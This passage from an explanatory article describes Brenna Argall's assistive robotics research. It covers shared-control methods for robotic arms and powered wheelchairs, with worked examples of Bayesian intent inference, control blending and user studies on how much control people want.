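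Argall was principal investigator on the other grant, which ran from September 2018 to May 2025 and used the body-machine interface. Earlier versions of that interface gave people only two control signals, too few for a robotic arm. Under the plan, a user with severe paralysis would start with a few signals and the software would supply the rest. As the user improved, the software would automatically hand over more of the motions, until the user controlled the whole arm alone. The researchers also wanted people to exercise the movement they still had, which fits the rehabilitation thinking that Argall attributes to the hospital.

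### Honours, students and colleagues

*Crain's Chicago Business* named Argall to its "40 under 40" list in 2016. The American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering (AIMBE) inducted her into its College of Fellows on 27 March 2023 (AIMBE, *Brenna Argall, Ph.D*, 2023). AIMBE describes its fellows as the top 2% of medical and biological engineers. She was one of 140 in that year's class and the eleventh fellow affiliated with the hospital. AIMBE cited her work on robotics and human-machine interfaces, with an emphasis on the rehabilitation of people with disabilities.

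Argall's students did much of the research behind these honours. Aditya Goil and Matthew Derry worked with her on getting wheelchairs through doorways, and Siddarth Jain worked on docking them at tables and finding places for a robotic hand to grasp. Deepak Gopinath studied mode switching and how users can customise a machine's help. Alexander Broad studied trust between people and machines, and worked on correcting a robotic arm in ordinary language, which is similar to Argall's doctoral research. Before her study of interfaces, Mahdieh Nejati Javaremi developed a way for wheelchairs to detect slopes and drop-offs.

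Argall is also one of the Northwestern collaborators in Human AugmentatioN via Dexterity (HAND), a research centre that the NSF began funding in 2024. It has $26 million for its first five years and could receive the same amount for another five, according to Northwestern University's *New center to improve robot dexterity*. Edward Colgate, a mechanical engineer, leads HAND, and Kevin Lynch, who heads Northwestern's robotics centre, directs HAND's research. They want to build versatile, inexpensive robot hands that people can operate without expertise. Colgate considers today's two-jawed grippers far too limited and says people with motor impairments, among others, might benefit from better hands.

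## How the laboratory divides control between person and machine

Suppose someone is using a joystick to make a robotic arm fetch a cup, and a plate is on the other side of the table. The person pushes the joystick to the right, towards the cup. The interface turns that movement into a signal, which the software interprets as a velocity for the robot's hand. The software uses this command and earlier ones to estimate which object the person wants, and computes a velocity that would take the hand to that object. A rule then combines the two velocities, and the arm moves the hand at the resulting velocity.

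The rule is often the weighted average, or linear blend:

u = (1 − α) × person + α × robot

Here α is the robot's share of control, not the person's, so 0 means full manual control.

Suppose the person commands the hand to move right at 10 centimetres a second. The cup is to the right and further forward, so the software commands 8 to the right and 6 forward. With α at 0.7, the hand moves right at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6 centimetres a second and forward at 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, with all of the forward movement coming from the software.

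Suppose the software wrongly infers that the person wants the plate, and commands 8 to the left and 6 forward. The same blend gives 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.6, so the hand moves left while the person pushes right. The hand moves right only if α is below about 0.56. At α = 0.35, it moves right, but slowly, at 3.7.

### Inferring the goal

Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, make α depend on how confident the software is about the goal. The software keeps a probability for each object and revises it with every observation:

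new probability of a goal ∝ P(observation | goal) × Σ P(goal | previous goal) × previous probability

The sign ∝ means the software rescales the results to add up to 1. The sum runs over all the goals the person might have had a moment ago, to allow for a change of mind. Jain and Argall set the chance of a change at 10% per step.

Suppose the cup and the plate each start with a 50% probability of being the person's goal, and a push to the right is four times as likely from someone who wants the cup as from someone who wants the plate. One push to the right raises the cup's probability to 80%. Before the next push, the allowance for a change of mind lowers it to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, and a second push to the right raises it to 92%.

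Confidence is the gap between the two most probable goals, which is 60 points after the first push and 84 after the second. At 30 points or less the robot gives no help. Between 30 and 90 points α rises in a straight line from 0 to a ceiling of 0.7, so in this example it is 0.35 and then 0.63. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out a subtraction and would take α above its own ceiling, so the straight line is presumably what Jain and Argall meant.)

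The allowance for a change of mind matters most when the inference is wrong. If the estimated probability that the person wants the plate is 95%, one push towards the cup cuts it to 61%. Confidence falls to 21 points and the robot stops helping. Without the allowance, the probability would still be 83% and α would be 0.41. The real system reacts more slowly because it averages observations over two seconds.

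Jain and Argall used two kinds of observation: how close the hand was to each object, and how well the person's command agreed with what the software would have done to reach it. A setting called the rationality index controls how much error the software allows for in the commands. They planned to fit it to each user, so that imprecise commands from someone using a difficult interface would count as weaker evidence.

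The method also assumes that the two kinds of observation are independent once the goal is fixed. They aren't quite independent, because pushing towards the cup also brings the hand closer to it. The software therefore probably counts some evidence twice, which would make it overconfident and give the robot too much control.

Twelve people without impairments, none of whom had used a robotic arm before, took part in the experiments. They first watched the arm replay 30 recorded movements among two to four objects, and called out which object it was heading for. They found this hard, and the software was right more often, partly because the people were more likely to say they were not sure. That caution may be better here, since Jain and Argall consider help towards the wrong goal worse than no help.

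The participants then drove the arm themselves with a three-axis joystick. They finished faster and changed modes less often with help than without it (p < 0.001 for both). They were also faster when the software used their commands as well as distance (p < 0.05). However, they drove without help first, then with the distance-only version, then with the fuller one, so practice may explain part of both gains.

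Gopinath and Argall developed a method they call "Help Me, Help You" to get clearer evidence of a person's goal from limited interfaces. The software chooses the control mode in which the person's next command would reveal most about the goal. If a cup and a plate are at the same height, for example, a left-right command could show which one the person wants, while an up-down command would not.

Other groups still use much the same update. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) adds the operator's gaze as evidence. In *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), a vision-language model (an AI model that handles both images and text) scores a fixed list of possible instructions. Its scores can jump when the camera view changes, so a Bayesian filter smooths them. That filter also assumes a 90% chance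 that the person's intent stays the same from one step to the next.

All these methods need a list of possible goals. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) had the robot make its own list, with no training for the particular task. A camera on the arm's wrist records an image with depth, an off-the-shelf program counts the objects, and a clustering algorithm divides the scene into that many groups, whose centres become the possible goals. The inference is simpler than Jain and Argall's and has no memory. It scores each goal by adding 0.3 times the agreement between the person's command and the robot's to 0.7 times a measure of closeness.

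Belsare and colleagues tested the camera-based version on 18 people recruited on a university campus, comparing it with unaided driving and with a version, based on earlier work from Argall's laboratory, that received the list of goals in advance. When the list was complete, the camera-based version came within about 10% of the list-based version's speed and beat unaided driving. In another task, the list omitted the object people had to grasp, and the list-based version did worse than unaided driving. One participant complained, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" People could overcome its assistance only because α never went above 0.8.

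This is the plate problem again, but here no amount of evidence can correct the error, because the right answer has no probability to raise. Both versions inferred goals in the same way and differed only in where their list of objects came from, so the result doesn't count against the laboratory's method of inference.

### Letting users set the amount of help

A ceiling of 0.7 or 0.8 reflects a designer's judgement about how much help people want. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2017), users made that judgement themselves by adjusting the arm's assistance until they were satisfied. An engineer would normally choose a score, such as task time, and have a computer find the settings that improve it most, but nobody can write down exactly how a particular person weighs speed against effort and control.

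Seventeen people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, took part in this pilot study, and all seventeen settled on a level of assistance. Some kept more control even though they did the task less well as a result, a choice that a computer optimising for performance would not have made for them. The chosen levels were not necessarily the best ones, since people may stop adjusting once the help is good enough. Four injured participants are also too few to show whether injury changes what people choose.

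### Intervening only when necessary

Blending a person's input with the robot's alters nearly every command the person gives, including good ones, once the robot's confidence is high. In *Learning Models for Shared Control of Human-Machine Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2018) instead left commands unchanged unless they opposed the best available action. They tested this on a simulated lunar lander, which is hard for beginners to fly because it keeps turning once it starts.

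The software first learns how the lander behaves from recordings of people flying it. It fits the model x′ = Ax + Bu, where x is the lander's state (its position, heading and their rates of change), u is the thrust, and x′ is the state a moment later. The method comes from Koopman operator theory, which can represent complicated motion with linear equations by adding variables. Broad and colleagues added almost none, so their model was close to an ordinary linear one.

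The software uses this model to calculate the best thrust for reaching a known landing point. It then checks the pilot's commands to the main engine and the side engines separately, without ever adding thrust of its own. If the pilot turns right when the best action is to turn left, the software blocks the turn but still passes on the pilot's main thrust.

Sixteen people each flew ten trials alone and ten with each of three versions of the model. Assistance from the software did not significantly increase the number of successful landings (p = 0.28). With assistance, successful flights were faster and more direct, and people stayed closer to the target even in failed flights. Broad and colleagues suggest that success still depended on the pilot's skill because the software only blocked commands. A limitation of such light intervention is that it gives no guidance to a pilot who doesn't know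 what to do.

The researchers had expected a model learned from each pilot's own flying to work best, but it did no better than a model learned from three other beginners or from an expert. The numbers in A and B also varied little from one pilot to another. Both results make sense because those numbers mainly describe the lander, which was the same for everyone.

The software also needed information about where the pilot wanted to land. A wheelchair usually has no such information about its driver. In *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, Loke, Goh and colleagues (2026) describe REACT, a program that neither needs the driver's goal nor tries to infer it. REACT applies the principle of minimal intervention, which they credit to a 2019 paper by Broad, Murphey and Argall.

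REACT works on top of the LUCI safety system, which divides the chair's surroundings into eight zones and sets a maximum safe speed and turning rate for each. If the driver heads for a door frame, LUCI slows the chair and stops it if necessary. REACT acts only when LUCI would slow the chair substantially. It then scores 21 headings within 60 degrees either side of the driver's for safety and for closeness to the driver's command. It steers the chair along the best heading, never faster than the driver commanded.

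REACT gives safety more weight than closeness to the driver's heading. Safety can shift a score by up to 125 points and closeness by at most about 52, so REACT will turn the chair quite sharply to keep it moving.

Loke and colleagues tested it with four people who use powered wheelchairs every day, over several visits to a busy hospital space. One was a man with a complete spinal cord injury who drove with a head array. He managed only one driving visit, because the test chair could not meet his seating needs. These are the safety incidents, such as collisions and emergency stops, for the other three:

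| Driver | Interface | No help | LUCI | LUCI and REACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with ALS | Joystick | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Man with spinal cord injury | Sip-and-puff | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| Man with cerebral palsy and impaired vision and hearing | Joystick | 33 | 4 | 7 |

The best evidence for REACT comes from the man using sip-and-puff. His clinician-rated driving score rose from 84 without help to 89 with LUCI and 96 with LUCI and REACT together. For the man with cerebral palsy, LUCI alone accounted for the large gain, and adding REACT brought slightly more incidents. Three drivers are too few to say which pattern is typical, and one author works for LUCI. Still, the participants were the system's intended users, which was not true of the lander study or Jain and Argall's.

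### Commands the person did not mean

Blending and blocking both usually start from the command the interface recorded. Argall distinguishes between the activation a user intended and the one the interface measured, and her interface-aware software uses the measured activation to estimate the intended one. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall took this approach in their 2020 work on accidental commands from a sip-and-puff straw.

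The reasoning is again Bayesian. Suppose a soft puff moves the robot and a hard puff changes the mode. Based on the state of the task, the software estimates a 90% chance that the person wants to move the robot and a 10% chance that they want to change mode. Earlier recordings show that 20% of this person's soft puffs register as hard, and that 90% of their hard puffs register correctly. The probability that the person intends a soft puff and it registers as hard is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while the probability that they intend a hard puff and it registers correctly is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the straw registers a hard puff, the person is twice as likely to have meant to move the robot as to change mode, so the software can block the mode change or replace it with another command.

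The 20% has to come from the individual, because people differ in how well they control their breath. The 90% is harder to get because it depends on knowing something about the task. In *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2024), Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall developed a version that doesn't depend on a particular task and tried it in case studies with people with spinal cord injuries. A longer account, *Task-agnostic and interface-aware handling of unintended interface operation for robot arm teleoperation* (2025), followed in a robotics journal. Case studies are a sensible way to test software fitted to one person, but they cannot show how many people it would help.

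The fit of the interface also matters. *A Customizable Fitting Protocol for the Body-Machine Interface* (Neylon, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of fitting the interface to one person with a spinal cord injury in the neck, who used it to control an arm in six dimensions. A standard placement was not good enough. Software can only partly correct a poor signal, so better fitting and better inference complement each other. Loke is also studying how to keep more of the information in interface signals.

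### How much control people want

Argall has warned that badly timed help takes away agency, and has said that most wheelchair users do not want a fully driverless chair. According to her 2015 keynote paper, a founding principle of the laboratory is that technology should make the person more able but "still ultimately in control".

Some people, though, may gladly hand over more control. Someone who finds steering exhausting or frightening may care more about getting to the kitchen than about driving there. People may also feel in control without steering. *Control Without Control* (2026) reports that implicit control of autonomous assistive robots, which spares people from directing every movement, reduced their workload while preserving their sense of control.

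Surveys mostly favour shared control over full autonomy or full manual control. *SARI* (2022), a paper on robots that learn from repeated use, cites two studies in which disabled adults who operate assistive robots had this preference. One of the two appears to be the tuning study by Gopinath, Jain and Argall, which had only four injured participants, so the evidence is weaker than the citation suggests.

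The experiment by Belsare and colleagues shows why researchers need to ask people about more than whether they feel in control. When stocking a shelf, participants rated their control at 6.2 out of 7 without help and 4.6 with the camera-based help, yet most preferred the help. When reaching for an object between two others, 38% preferred to operate the arm without help. Three of the 18 preferred no help in every task, even the task in which the robot had a complete list of goals. People evidently value control, but many will give up some of it for less work. The participants were mostly young people on a campus who used the arm for under an hour, and someone who depends on one every day might choose differently.

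The wheelchair study is closer to that situation. In the final driving session, the man with cerebral palsy rated his comfort at 2 out of 7 without help, 6 with LUCI, and 7 with both LUCI and REACT. The other two participants rated all three conditions at 7. The man with cerebral palsy and the man with the head array also chose to drive up a van ramp, which their caregivers normally do for them. Both said they were confident doing so only with assistance, so more automation gave them more independence.

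This supports the reply to Argall for partial automation, but no one in the study tried a chair that drove itself. It also supports her concern about timing. The man with cerebral palsy rated his performance and confidence highest with REACT, but his answers suggested he would use it less in his own surroundings. Loke and colleagues think the unexpected changes of direction may have disoriented him, given his impaired vision. When he could try different settings, he chose one that redirected the chair less.
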